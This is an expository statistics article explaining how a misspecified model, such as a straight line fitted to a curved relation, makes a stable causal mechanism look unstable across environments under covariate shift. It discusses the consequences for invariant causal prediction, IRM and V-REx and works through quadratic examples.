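# How a Misspecified Model Makes a Stable Causal Relation Look Unstable When Its Inputs Shift

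## What do invariance, covariate shift and misspecification mean?

Invariance-based learning is a family of methods in statistics and machine learning that compare several data sources and keep the relations that hold in all of them. Researchers call each data source an *environment*, which might be a hospital, a country or one round of an experiment. The way an outcome depends on its direct causes tends to stay the same when the place, period or way of measuring changes, while a mere correlation often does not. Researchers therefore use these methods to find which inputs cause an outcome and to build predictors that still work on data from a new source. The comparison between environments almost always relies on a fitted model. If the model is too simple for the true relation, the fits can differ between environments even though the relation is the same in each.

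### Causes, effects and two hospitals

*Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of several hospitals that record their patients' characteristics and diagnoses. The share of smokers differs from hospital to hospital, but the relation between smoking and lung cancer does not. Smoking is a *causal feature*, meaning a direct cause, or "parent", of the target $Y$, which here is the presence of lung cancer.

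A second input in the records could be whether a doctor referred the patient to a cancer specialist. A referral predicts cancer well, but it is a consequence of the disease, and hospitals differ in how freely they refer. It is therefore a *spurious feature*, an input that predicts $Y$ without causing it and whose relation to $Y$ can change. Wong and colleagues write $X_{\text{inv}}$ for the causal features and $X_{\text{spu}}$ for the spurious ones, and split the distribution of the data in each environment into three factors: how the causal features are distributed, how the target depends on them, and how the spurious features depend on the target. The first and third factors can differ between environments, but the second is the same in all of them.

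To illustrate the asymmetry with invented numbers, suppose 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have lung cancer at both hospital A and hospital B, but 20% of A's patients smoke, compared with 40% of B's. Cancer then affects 2.8% of patients at A and 4.6% at B. Suppose both hospitals refer 90% of patients with cancer and 5% of those without. Among referred patients, 34% have cancer at A and 46% at B. The hospitals follow the same referral rule, but a referral is stronger evidence of cancer at B because cancer is more common there. If B also becomes more cautious and refers 20% of its cancer-free patients, the share of its referred patients who have cancer drops to 18%, while the cancer rates among its smokers and non-smokers remain 10% and 1%.

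### Why the distribution of Y given its causes stays fixed

The formal tool behind this is the *structural causal model*. In the version that Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use, every variable has an equation

$$X_i \leftarrow f_i(\mathrm{Pa}(X_i), N_i),$$

with $\mathrm{Pa}(X_i)$ the direct causes of $X_i$ and $N_i$ a random noise term, independent of the other noise terms. No variable may cause itself by a roundabout route. The function and the noise together form the variable's *mechanism*. An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms, and each such replacement yields a new environment.

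For the target, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, write

$$Y^e=g(X^e_{S^*},\varepsilon^e),\qquad \varepsilon^e\sim F_\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } X^e_{S^*},$$

where $S^*$ is the set of direct causes. Hold the causes at some value $x$. Only the noise is still random, so $Y$ has the distribution of $g(x,\varepsilon)$, which depends on $g$ and $F_\varepsilon$ and on nothing else. An intervention on some other variable may change how often $x$ occurs, or what $Y$ goes on to affect. It leaves $g$ and $F_\varepsilon$ alone.

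The argument holds under three conditions. First, there must be no intervention on $Y$'s mechanism, such as a new carcinogen in one city's air. Second, the set of causes must be complete. If asbestos also causes lung cancer and the records omit it, the relation between smoking and cancer can differ between a shipyard town and its neighbour. Third, no hidden factor may drive both smoking and cancer, because that would tie the noise to the causes, which the equation forbids. Arjovsky and colleagues assume slightly less than Peters and colleagues. They require only that the mean of $Y$ given its causes stay the same between environments, and let the variance of $Y$'s noise change.

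Their introductory example shows the effect on regression coefficients. Let $X_1$ be Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ equal $X_1$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $X_2$ equal $Y$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. One environment has $\sigma^2=10$ and the other has $\sigma^2=20$. Regressing $Y$ on its cause $X_1$ gives a slope of 1 in both environments. Regressing $Y$ on its effect $X_2$ gives a slope of 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. The coefficients also change between environments when the regression includes both inputs. The slope on $X_1$ alone is stable partly because $Y$ is a linear function of $X_1$ plus noise, so a straight line is the correct model.

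### Shifts in the inputs and shifts in the relation

Any joint distribution factors into $P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$, and either factor can change between environments. *Covariate shift* is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) adopts this standard assumption. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) calls a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ *concept shift*.

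Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on what $X$ contains. If $X$ includes the referral, B's more cautious referral rule changes $P(Y\mid X)$, so this is concept shift, although lung cancer arises exactly as before. A change in the relation between $Y$ and *all* the inputs therefore does not show that $Y$'s mechanism has changed. Wong and colleagues assume that only $P(Y\mid X_{\text{inv}})$ stays fixed while the distribution of the causal features changes. They consider this narrower assumption more realistic for hospital data. Such a *shift in the causal features* is covariate shift confined to the causes. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that ordinary covariate shift is the special case in which one can keep every input and still have an invariant relation.

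### Predictor classes and misspecification

A learning method does not choose among all conceivable functions. It has a *predictor class* $\mathcal F$, such as the straight lines, and picks a member. The *best-in-class predictor* in environment $e$ is the member with the lowest expected loss there:

$$f^*_e=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E_e\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

This is a property of the environment's whole population, with no sampling error in it. Under squared loss, and with every function in the class, $f^*_e$ is the conditional mean $\mathbb E_e[Y\mid X]$. With a smaller class it is the member that comes closest to the conditional mean on average. Zhang and colleagues make this explicit for predictors of the form $h(x)^\top\theta$, where $h(x)$ is a fixed list of basis functions and $\theta$ a vector of coefficients. If $f$ is the true conditional mean and $\sigma^2$ the variance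 of the noise, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\big[\{f(x)-h(x)^\top\theta\}^2\big]+\sigma^2,$$

and the average runs over the inputs of the population in question.

*Misspecification* means that the class does not contain the true conditional mean of $Y$ given the causes (or the true conditional distribution, for methods that model all of it). It cannot occur in the hospital example if smoking is a yes-or-no variable and the only input, because a straight line can pass through any two points. If the input is cigarettes per day instead, the risk may follow a curve that no line matches. The standard example in the literature is a quadratic true function modeled with a class of linear functions. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) uses it to explain a classic result by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. Adding $x^2$ to the basis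 functions removes the misspecification in that example, since "linear" in Zhang and colleagues' setting means linear in the coefficients.

If the model class is correctly specified, the distribution of the inputs does not matter in large samples. Plain training on the source data then also finds the best predictor for the test data, according to *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023). But whether a class is correctly specified depends partly on the range of the inputs. Zhang and colleagues require the class to match the truth only at inputs that occur in the source or target population, and almost any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a short enough range. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes the same effect in medicine, where an over-constrained model may fit well in some regions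 of the input space and badly in others.

"Misspecification" also has a wider sense. Peters and colleagues discuss hidden variables and interventions on the target as misspecification, and Arjovsky and colleagues include hidden confounders. In those cases the causal assumptions fail. Misspecification in the narrow sense concerns only the class of functions, so $Y$'s mechanism stays intact and the causal assumptions still hold.

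### Three criteria of invariance

*Invariant causal prediction* (ICP), the method of Peters and colleagues, tests every subset $S$ of the inputs. In its general form the null hypothesis for $S$ is that

$$Y^e\mid X^e_S=x\quad\text{and}\quad Y^{f}\mid X^{f}_S=x\quad\text{have the same distribution}$$

for all environments $e,f$ and every $x$ for which both distributions exist. ICP then reports what the accepted sets have in common:

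$$\hat S=\bigcap_{S:\,H_{0,S}\ \text{not rejected}} S.$$

The hospital example shows why one takes the intersection of the accepted sets. Suppose A and B use the same referral rule. Given enough data, the test rejects the empty set, because cancer rates differ between the hospitals, and it rejects referral alone. It accepts smoking alone. It also accepts smoking and referral together, because among smokers, and likewise among non-smokers, a referral is equally informative at both hospitals. Smoking is the only variable in both accepted sets.

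If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, then $\hat S$ contains only true causes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof takes one line: a non-cause can enter the intersection only if the test has rejected $S^*$, the true set. So the guarantee hangs on the null hypothesis being true for $S^*$. In the general form, the causal mechanism makes it true. Peters and colleagues, however, develop the method mostly for linear models, where the null hypothesis reads

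$$H_{0,S}:\ \text{some } \gamma, F_\varepsilon \text{ satisfy, for all } e:\quad \gamma^e(S)=\gamma,\quad Y^e=X^e\gamma+\varepsilon^e,\quad \varepsilon^e\perp X^e_S,\quad \varepsilon^e\sim F_\varepsilon.$$

Here $\gamma^e(S)$ is the vector of least-squares coefficients from regressing $Y$ on the inputs in $S$ in environment $e$, with zeros for all other inputs, and $\perp$ means independence. The formula, which omits the intercept, means that one linear equation with one error distribution fits every environment. The true causes satisfy it only if their mechanism is both stable and linear.

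*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues, replaces the search over subsets with a learned representation $\Phi$, which turns raw inputs such as pixels into features, and a final predictor $w$ on top of it. With $R^e$ for the expected loss in environment $e$, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for all } e.$$

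IRM considers features $\Phi(X^e)$ for which a single function $w$ of the features minimizes the loss in every environment $e$, and among these it chooses the features that predict best. If $w$ may be any function and the loss is squared error, the constraint requires the conditional means $\mathbb E[Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e)=h]$ to be equal wherever the environments' feature values overlap. If $w$ must be linear, the constraint instead requires the same linear function to be a best linear fit in every environment.

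The optimisation is hard, because each constraint contains a minimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, lets $\Phi$ output the prediction itself, fixes $w$ as the number 1, and penalises the slope of the loss at that point:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

For squared loss the gradient equals $2\,\mathbb E_e[\Phi(X)(\Phi(X)-Y)]$. It is zero in an environment when multiplying all predictions by a common factor would not lower the loss there. This condition is much weaker than invariance of the conditional mean, and Arjovsky and colleagues concede that a predictor can reach zero penalty without being invariant.

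*Variance risk extrapolation* (V-REx), which Krueger and colleagues proposed, compares one number per environment, the average loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\}\big)+\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters and $m$ the number of environments. At $\beta=0$ this is ordinary training on the summed loss. A large $\beta$ forces the losses to be equal, if necessary by making the predictor worse where it did well. The causal predictor has equal losses across environments when $Y$ is equally hard to predict at every input, which Krueger and colleagues assume for their causal results. The invented hospitals violate this assumption. A predictor that gives the exact risks, 10% for smokers and 1% for non-smokers, has an expected squared error of 0.09 for a smoker and about 0.01 for a non-smoker, which averages to 0.026 at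 A and 0.042 at B. V-REx would penalise this predictor although it is correct, so uneven noise can cause trouble even without misspecification.

### Two kinds of equality

The general null hypothesis of ICP concerns the conditional distribution of $Y$, which doesn't depend on what model is fitted. The best-in-class predictors $f^*_A$ and $f^*_B$ also depend on the model class and on where each hospital's inputs lie, so they can differ even when the conditional distribution is the same at both hospitals. For example, suppose $Y=X^2$ plus noise and the model class is straight lines. The best line has slope 2 where $X$ clusters symmetrically around 1, and slope 6 where it clusters symmetrically around 3. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) illustrates this with two pictures, in which two input distributions give different best lines when the true mean is curved and the same line when it is straight.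 Two different curves can also share a best line, so matching predictors don't imply that the conditional distributions are the same.

In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) call a fitted quantity, such as a slope, well-specified for a given conditional distribution of $Y$ if its value does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. They expect most quantities in real data to fail that standard. A difference in the best-in-class predictor between environments where the mechanism of $Y$ is the same may be called *apparent non-invariance*. Statisticians who pool published studies already encounter something like it, which they call "parameter heterogeneity", and the companion paper *Models as Approximations I* (2014) lists differing input distributions combined with a wrong model as one possible source. A plot would reveal this cause if there were only one input,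 but it can be nearly impossible to diagnose when there are several and the published reports give only summary statistics for each.

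## Why does the best predictor change when only the inputs shift?

For a single input and squared loss, a few lines of algebra show where apparent non-invariance comes from. Write the true conditional mean of $Y$ as a straight line plus a remainder:

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid X=x]=a+bx+r(x).$$

The mechanism of $Y$ fixes this function, so $a$, $b$ and $r$ are the same in every environment. The best line in environment $e$ has a slope equal to the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $X$. The noise in $Y$ averages to zero at every $x$ and adds nothing to the covariance, so

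$$\beta_e=b+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_e(r(X),X)}{\mathrm{Var}_e(X)}.$$

The fraction is the slope of the line that best fits the remainder $r$. It is zero if $r$ is zero, so every environment then has slope $b$. If $r$ is curved, the fraction depends on which part of the curve the inputs cover. *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* (2021) notes the same dependence for linear models with any number of inputs.

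We can choose any line $a+bx$, because the remainder absorbs any change to it. If we choose the best line for one environment, A, the remainder has zero covariance with $X$ in A, and the slope of the best line in another environment, B, differs from A's by exactly $\mathrm{Cov}_B(r(X),X)/\mathrm{Var}_B(X)$. *Bias-Aware External-Model-Assisted Inference in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026) makes the same choice with many inputs, and finds that a remainder uncorrelated with the inputs in one population is generally correlated with them in another. Zhang and colleagues likewise measure a linear model's approximation error from the best linear fit for the target population, so the error at a given $x$ depends on which population the line is fitted to.

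### A quadratic relation in two environments

Suppose that $Y$ has one cause, $X_1$, and that

$$Y=X_1+0.5\,X_1^2+N,$$

where the noise $N$ has mean 0 and variance 0.5 and is independent of $X_1$. In environment A, $X_1$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.5. In environment B its mean is 2 and its variance is again 0.5. The equation for $Y$ is the same in both.

The remainder here is $0.5x^2$. For a normal variable with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the covariance of $X^2$ with $X$ is $2mv$, so the best slope is $1+0.5\cdot 2mv/v=1+m$. The best lines are $0.25+x$ in A and $-1.75+3x$ in B. An analyst who interpreted the slopes as causal effects would conclude that an extra unit of $X_1$ adds 1 to $Y$ in A and 3 in B.

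Each slope correctly describes the part of the curve where that environment's data lie. Buja and colleagues explain in the first part of *Models as Approximations* that a least-squares slope is a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of observations, with more weight on pairs that are farther apart in $x$. On this curve, the line through the points at $x$ and $x'$ has slope $1+(x+x')/2$. The midpoints of the pairs centre on 0 in A and on 2 in B, and the weighted averages are 1 and 3. In an environment centred on $-2$, the best slope would be $-1$, so the sign of a cause's coefficient can also depend on where the inputs lie.

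The table gives the expected squared error, or risk, of several predictors. The pooled line is the best line for a dataset drawn half from A and half from B.

| Predictor | Risk in A | Risk in B |
|---|---|---|
| A's best line, $0.25+x$ | 0.625 | 6.625 |
| B's best line, $-1.75+3x$ | 6.625 | 0.625 |
| Pooled line, $0.25+2x$ | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| True curve, $x+0.5x^2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Noise accounts for 0.5 of every entry. Each environment's best line adds 0.125 in its own environment for the curvature it misses, and 6.125 in the other, which is 49 times as much. The pooled line has the same risk in both environments, 0.5 higher than that of each environment's own line. This difference is the *excess risk of a common predictor*. The true curve has no such excess risk, but it is not in the class of straight lines.

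*Assumption Lean Regression* describes how this effect could mislead someone analyzing income. Suppose income depends on education through the same curve for women and men, but the two groups have different distributions of education. Straight lines fitted to each group then have different slopes. The analyst may add an interaction term between gender and education and interpret it as a difference in how income depends on education, although the groups differ only in how much education they have.

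### Only a linear mean gives the same slopes under all inputs

Buja and colleagues prove that, among all joint distributions that share one conditional mean function, the least-squares coefficients are independent of the input distribution if and only if that function is linear. A linear conditional mean function is itself the best linear fit for any input distribution.

Their proof of the converse uses input distributions concentrated on as few points as possible. With one input and an intercept, two points are enough, and the best line passes through the curve at both. In the example, the best line has slope 1.5 if half the inputs are 0 and half are 1, and slope 3.5 if half are 2 and half are 3. The best line is the same for every such pair of points only if the mean is itself a straight line, so for any nonlinear mean there are two input distributions with different best lines.

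The result guarantees only that some pair of input distributions gives different coefficients, so particular shifts may leave the coefficients unchanged. The coefficients depend only on the mean function and the distribution of the inputs, so they don't change when the noise is larger in one environment than in another.

In the sequel, Buja and colleagues base their general notion of a well-specified quantity on this property of linear means. In symbols, a fitted quantity $\theta$ is well-specified for a conditional distribution $P_{Y\mid X}$ if

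$$\theta(P_{Y\mid X}\otimes P_X)=\theta(P_{Y\mid X}\otimes P'_X)$$

for all acceptable input distributions $P_X$ and $P'_X$. The symbol $\otimes$ combines a conditional distribution and an input distribution into a joint one. "Acceptable" rules out cases where the fit has no unique solution, such as two inputs that are exact copies of each other.

Under this definition, whether a quantity is well-specified depends on both the quantity and the conditional distribution. The least-squares slopes are well-specified whenever the conditional mean is linear, even if the noise variance differs across inputs. The average noise variance is well-specified only if the noise variance is the same at every input. Even the average of $Y$ is well-specified only if its conditional mean is the same at every input.

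Ridge regression with a fixed penalty on the squared size of the coefficients can make a stable relation look unstable when the inputs shift, even if the true mean is linear and the predictor class therefore contains it. With one input of mean 0, a true slope of 1 and a penalty weight of 0.5, the fitted slope is $v/(v+0.5)$, where $v$ is the input's variance. The fitted slope is 0.50 when $v = 0.5$ and 0.67 when $v = 1$. To remove this dependence, Buja and colleagues let the penalty change in proportion to the second moments of the inputs.

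*Model Specification Test with Unlabeled Data* (2019) draws a similar definition from the study of covariate shift. Under this definition, a correctly specified model's error must have mean zero for every input distribution. The paper notes that most specification tests check this only on the training data.

### How far the slope can move

No correlation exceeds 1 in size, which limits how far the remainder can tilt the fitted line:

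$$\left|\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_e(r(X),X)}{\mathrm{Var}_e(X)}\right|\le\frac{\mathrm{sd}_e(r(X))}{\mathrm{sd}_e(X)}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\mathrm{sd}_e(X)}\qquad\text{if }|r(x)|\le\varepsilon\text{ for all }x.$$

The slope in any environment is thus within $\varepsilon/\mathrm{sd}_e(X)$ of $b$, and the slopes in two environments differ by at most the sum of their bounds. A ripple of height 0.1 in the true curve can change the slope by at most 0.1 if the input has standard deviation 1, and by at most 1 if the standard deviation is 0.1.

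In the quadratic example, the remainder $0.5x^2$ grows without limit, so only the middle expression applies. It gives a bound of 2.06 on the movement in B, where the actual movement is 2, and 0.5 in A, where the actual movement is 0. The bound is nearly exact in B because the curve is close to straight over B's inputs.

As the range of inputs narrows, a smooth curve's departure from a straight line shrinks faster than the standard deviation in the denominator, so a wrong model can look correct, as Buja and colleagues point out. If the variance of $X_1$ in the example is reduced from 0.5 to 0.05 in both environments, the curvature adds only 0.00125 to the risk of each environment's own line, against 0.5 from noise. No sample of ordinary size would reveal it, yet the slopes are still 1 and 3. A good fit within every environment therefore does not show that a difference between the lines comes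 from the mechanism.

With several inputs, *collinearity*, a near-linear relation among the inputs, can enlarge the drift. Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, consider a true mean that is linear up to a remainder of at most $\delta$. They show that even with unlimited data, the vector of fitted slopes can be off by as much as $\delta/\gamma$, where $\gamma^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix. This eigenvalue is the variance of the inputs in the direction in which they vary least. For two inputs with variance 1 and correlation $\rho\ge 0$, it equals $1-\rho$, so the bound is $\delta$ for uncorrelated inputs and $10\,\delta$ at a correlation of 0.99.

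Suppose that $Y$ is 0.1 higher than a linear function of $X_1$ and $X_2$ predicts whenever $X_1>X_2$, and 0.1 lower otherwise. If the inputs are standard normal and uncorrelated, this step adds about 0.06 to the best slope on $X_1$ and subtracts as much from the slope on $X_2$. At a correlation of 0.99, the changes are about 0.56 in each direction, because $X_1-X_2$ is almost always tiny and a line must be steep in that difference to follow a step of fixed height. The best coefficients can therefore differ greatly between an environment where the inputs move together and one where they vary separately, even though the original linear function is never wrong by more than 0.1 in either.

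A single predictor can do well in every environment even when the best-fit coefficients differ greatly between them. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies general function classes that contain some $\bar f$ within $\varepsilon$ of the true mean at every input. Apart from noise, the squared error of $\bar f$ is then at most $\varepsilon^2$ in every environment. But the best-in-class predictor for A need not be $\bar f$, because it minimizes average error over A's inputs and may do badly at inputs that are rare there. If every input is at most $C$ times as likely in B as in A, using A's best predictor in B can multiply its squared error by up to $C$, an effect the paper calls *misspecification amplification*. In the quadratic example no finite $C$ exists, because the ratio of the two normal densities has no upper limit.

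### Shifts that leave the slope unchanged

When the inputs are normal, Stein's lemma reduces the covariance formula for the best slope to the average steepness of the true curve, $\mathbb E_e[\mu'(X)]$, where $\mu$ is the conditional mean and $\mu'$ its derivative. In the example, the steepness at $x$ is $1+x$, which averages to $1+m$ whatever the variance. Changing only the variance therefore doesn't change the best slope when $\mu$ is quadratic, but it does change the intercept and the risk (average loss). If the variance in A doubles from 0.5 to 1, the intercept of the best line rises from 0.25 to 0.50 and its risk from 0.625 to 1.

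A cubic term makes the best slope depend on the variance of the input. Suppose the true mean is $x^3$ and $X$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $v$. The best slope is then the average of the steepness $3x^2$, which is $3v$, so doubling the variance from 0.5 to 1 doubles the best slope from 1.5 to 3. By contrast, when several inputs are jointly normal with mean 0, quadratic remainders, including products such as $X_1X_2$, are uncorrelated with every input under any covariance matrix. *Bias-Aware External-Model-Assisted Inference in High-Dimensional Regression* finds that a changed covariance generally moves the best linear fit, with an exception for remainders that have this property.

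The protection also relies on the symmetry of the normal distribution. For inputs of any shape, the best slope in the quadratic example is

$$1+m+\frac{\mathbb E[(X_1-m)^3]}{2v},$$

and the last term is zero only if the third central moment is zero. Suppose $X_1$ has the same mean and variance as in A, but follows an exponential distribution shifted to have mean 0, which has a long right tail. The slope is then 1.71 instead of 1. Two environments can agree on the mean and variance of every input and still have different best lines.

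### Other losses and larger classes

The argument does not depend on straight lines or squared error. For any loss $\ell$ and any predictor $f$, the expected loss in environment $e$ is

$$\mathbb E_e[\ell(f(X),Y)]=\int L(f(x),x)\,p_e(x)\,dx,\qquad L(u,x)=\mathbb E[\ell(u,Y)\mid X=x].$$

The mechanism of $Y$ fixes $L$, the expected loss of predicting $u$ at input $x$. The environment affects a predictor's overall loss only through the weights $p_e(x)$ used to average $L$ over inputs. If some predictor in the class minimises $L$ at every $x$, it is the best predictor whatever the weights. Otherwise, lowering the loss at some inputs means raising it at others, and the best predictor depends on how common those inputs are. Attempts to remove this effect by reweighting the data start from the same weighted average.

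Buja and colleagues prove the first half of this argument for maximum likelihood and related methods. For methods that solve an equation of the form $\mathbb E[\psi(\theta;Y,X)]=0$, they show that a solution is well-specified exactly when one value of $\theta$ solves the equation separately at every input. If no member of the class is optimal everywhere, a given shift may still leave the best predictor unchanged. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* claims only that the best predictors for training and test data may differ when a class is misspecified.

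Whether a model is misspecified depends on the loss. A line fitted by least absolute deviations, which minimises the average size of the errors instead of their squares, is stable if the conditional *median* of $Y$ is linear. In the quadratic example, the conditional mean and median coincide if the noise is symmetric, so the lines fitted by least squares and least absolute deviations both change as the inputs shift. But suppose that $Y=X+X^2(E-1)$, where $E$ is exponential with mean 1 and independent of $X$. The conditional mean is the straight line $x$, while the conditional median is the curve $x-0.31x^2$. Least squares then gives the same line under all inputs, but the line fitted by least absolute deviations can change when the inputs shift.

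Logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes behaves the same way. Suppose a disease affects 10% of people at dose 0, 20% at dose 1 and 60% at dose 2. A hospital that sees only doses 0 and 1 will find that each unit of dose multiplies the odds of disease by 2.25, while one that sees only doses 1 and 2 will find a factor of 6. Each hospital's model fits its own two risks exactly, but no single logistic curve in the dose passes through all three risks.

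Much of this theory goes back to the econometrician Halbert White. Buja and colleagues cite his 1980 paper, *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions*, for the dependence of the best line on the inputs. His 1982 article, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, extends the analysis beyond least squares and shows that the estimate from a wrong model still converges to a well-defined limit, although that limit may not be the parameter of interest. In *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, a review of White's later book, the statistician Shalizi describes the limit as the best approximation to the truth in relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a regression model, that measure averages over the inputs, so each environment can have its own limit. More data brings each estimate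 closer to its own limit but doesn't reduce the differences between the limits.

The inputs also affect how much an estimate varies within one environment. Two random samples from A contain slightly different values of $X_1$, so lines fitted to the curve would have different slopes even if $Y$ had no noise. In large samples of size $n$, the variance of the fitted slope in the example is $2.25/n$, of which $1/n$ comes from noise and $1.25/n$ from curvature. The textbook formula gives only $1.25/n$ in total because it treats every deviation from the line as noise unrelated to $X_1$. As a result, a 5% test based on this formula would find a difference in slope between two large samples from A about 14% of the time. White's "sandwich" estimator of the standard error is correct in large samples. Statisticians know it mainly as a remedy for uneven noise, but Buja and colleagues stress that it also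 accounts for nonlinearity.

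## What do statistical tests of invariance conclude about the true causes?

Suppose an analyst has data on $X_1$ and $Y$ from both environments of the quadratic example and uses invariant causal prediction to test the two possible sets of inputs, the empty set and $\{X_1\}$. With enough data, a test that compares whole conditional distributions would reject the empty set, because $Y$ averages 0.25 in A and 4.25 in B. It would accept $\{X_1\}$, because $Y$ given $X_1$ has the same distribution in both. More generally, *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) shows that, under two conditions on the environments, the sets that pass such a comparison are exactly those that contain all the parents of $Y$ and none of its descendants, the variables that $Y$ affects directly or indirectly. Linear ICP makes a narrower comparison and rejects $\{X_1\}$, even though $X_1$ is the true cause.

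### How linear ICP rejects the true cause

Peters and colleagues propose two versions of the linear test. Their Method I uses a test that the economist Gregory Chow devised in 1960 to check whether two regressions have the same coefficients. For a candidate set $S$ and an environment $e$, it goes as follows:

1. Fit a line by least squares to all the data from outside $e$.
2. Use that line to predict $Y$ in $e$, and collect the prediction errors in a vector $D$.
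3. Compute
$$\frac{D^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}D}{\hat\sigma^2\,n_e},$$
where $n_e$ is the number of observations in $e$, $\hat\sigma^2$ is the residual variance outside $e$, and $\Sigma_D$ allows for the uncertainty in the fitted line.
4. Compare the result with an $F$ distribution, which it follows if one line holds everywhere and the noise is Gaussian with constant variance. Reject $S$ if the p-value is below $\alpha$ divided by the number of environments, for any choice of $e$.

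In large samples the $F$ distribution concentrates around 1. For $S=\{X_1\}$ in the quadratic example, B's line has a mean squared error of 6.625 in A and 0.625 in B. With equally many observations from each environment, the statistic approaches 2.6. This is smaller than the ratio of the two errors because $\Sigma_D$ also accounts for uncertainty in B's line. At $\alpha=0.05$ the threshold is about 2.6 with 20 observations per environment, so the test may or may not reject. With 100 observations the threshold is about 1.5, and the test will almost always reject. For the empty set, with A's mean as the prediction for B, the statistic approaches 11.7. Linear ICP therefore rejects both sets and identifies no cause, although $X_1$ is the only cause and its effect on $Y$ is the same in A and B.

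An ordinary false rejection comes from an unlucky sample. If the null hypothesis is true, a valid 5% test rejects it at most 5% of the time at any sample size, and a test on a fresh sample will probably not reject it. Here the null hypothesis is false because the two best lines differ, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of that difference more precise.

A much weaker curve shows this more clearly. Let $Y=X_1+0.05\,X_1^2+N$, with the same inputs and noise as before. The best slopes are 1 in A and 1.2 in B, and the curvature adds only about 0.001 to a noise variance of 0.5, so a straight line would appear to fit very well in either environment. With 50 observations from each, the difference between the slopes is about one standard error, and a test that compares them will usually accept $\{X_1\}$, the true cause. With 5,000 from each, the difference is about ten standard errors, and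 the test would reject $\{X_1\}$.

### Where the guarantee uses the true set

Written as a formula, ICP's guarantee is a chain of two inequalities:

$$P[\hat S\subseteq S^*]\ \ge\ P[H_{0,S^*}\text{ not rejected}]\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

The first inequality holds for any model, but the second requires $H_{0,S^*}$ to be true. In the quadratic example, the middle probability goes to zero as the sample grows, so the lower bound it gives on the probability of a correct report also goes to zero.

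*Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models* (Mey and Castro, 2024) points out that the test only has to be reliable for the set of true causes, so errors on other sets can't invalidate the guarantee.

*On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) derives $H_{0,S^*}$ by assuming that there are no latent variables and no interventions on $Y$. The quadratic example satisfies both assumptions, but it violates the linear structural equation from which the derivation starts. The usual list of assumptions is easy to misread because it omits linearity, which is already part of that equation.

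ICP's confidence intervals have the same weakness. They should cover the true causal coefficients with probability at least $1-2\alpha$, but the quadratic example has no single coefficient to cover, because the effect of a small increase in $X_1$ depends on the current value of $X_1$.

### The true causes may still pass

Peters and colleagues consider what ICP reports when its assumptions fail. Its guarantee still holds if the null hypothesis remains true for the parents of $Y$. The linear fit stays the same, for example, if the environments differ only in variables that $Y$ affects. But then the distribution of $Y$ is also the same in every environment, so the empty set passes the invariance test and ICP identifies no causes. ICP can identify a cause only if the distribution of the causes shifts, and that same shift can change the best linear fit when the model is misspecified.

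The parents can also pass because a practical test checks less than the full null hypothesis. Method II, the faster version, fits one line to the pooled data and tests whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in every environment. This comparison is the default in the method's R package, according to its manual, *Invariant Causal Prediction* (Meinshausen, 2019). With equally many observations from A and B, the pooled line is $0.25+2x$. Its residuals have mean 0 and variance 1.125 in both environments, so the default test accepts $\{X_1\}$ and ICP correctly identifies $X_1$.

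That success is luck, because the pooled line is too steep in A and too flat in B by the same amount, and the default test doesn't detect the difference. The residuals have a correlation of $-0.67$ with $X_1$ in A and $+0.67$ in B, which the package's "correlation" option would detect. If A supplies four times as many observations as B, the residual means become $-0.11$ in A and $0.42$ in B, and the variances become 0.90 and 1.42, so with enough data the default test rejects $\{X_1\}$ too.

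Adding an environment can have the same effect. With a third environment of equal size in which $X_1$ is centred on 4, the mean residuals are 0.67 in A, $-1.33$ in B and 0.67 in the new one. ICP, which previously returned $X_1$, now returns no causes. Peters and colleagues show that when the model is right, the set of causes ICP can identify never shrinks as environments are added. The set can shrink when the model is misspecified, so gathering more varied data is not safe advice in that case.

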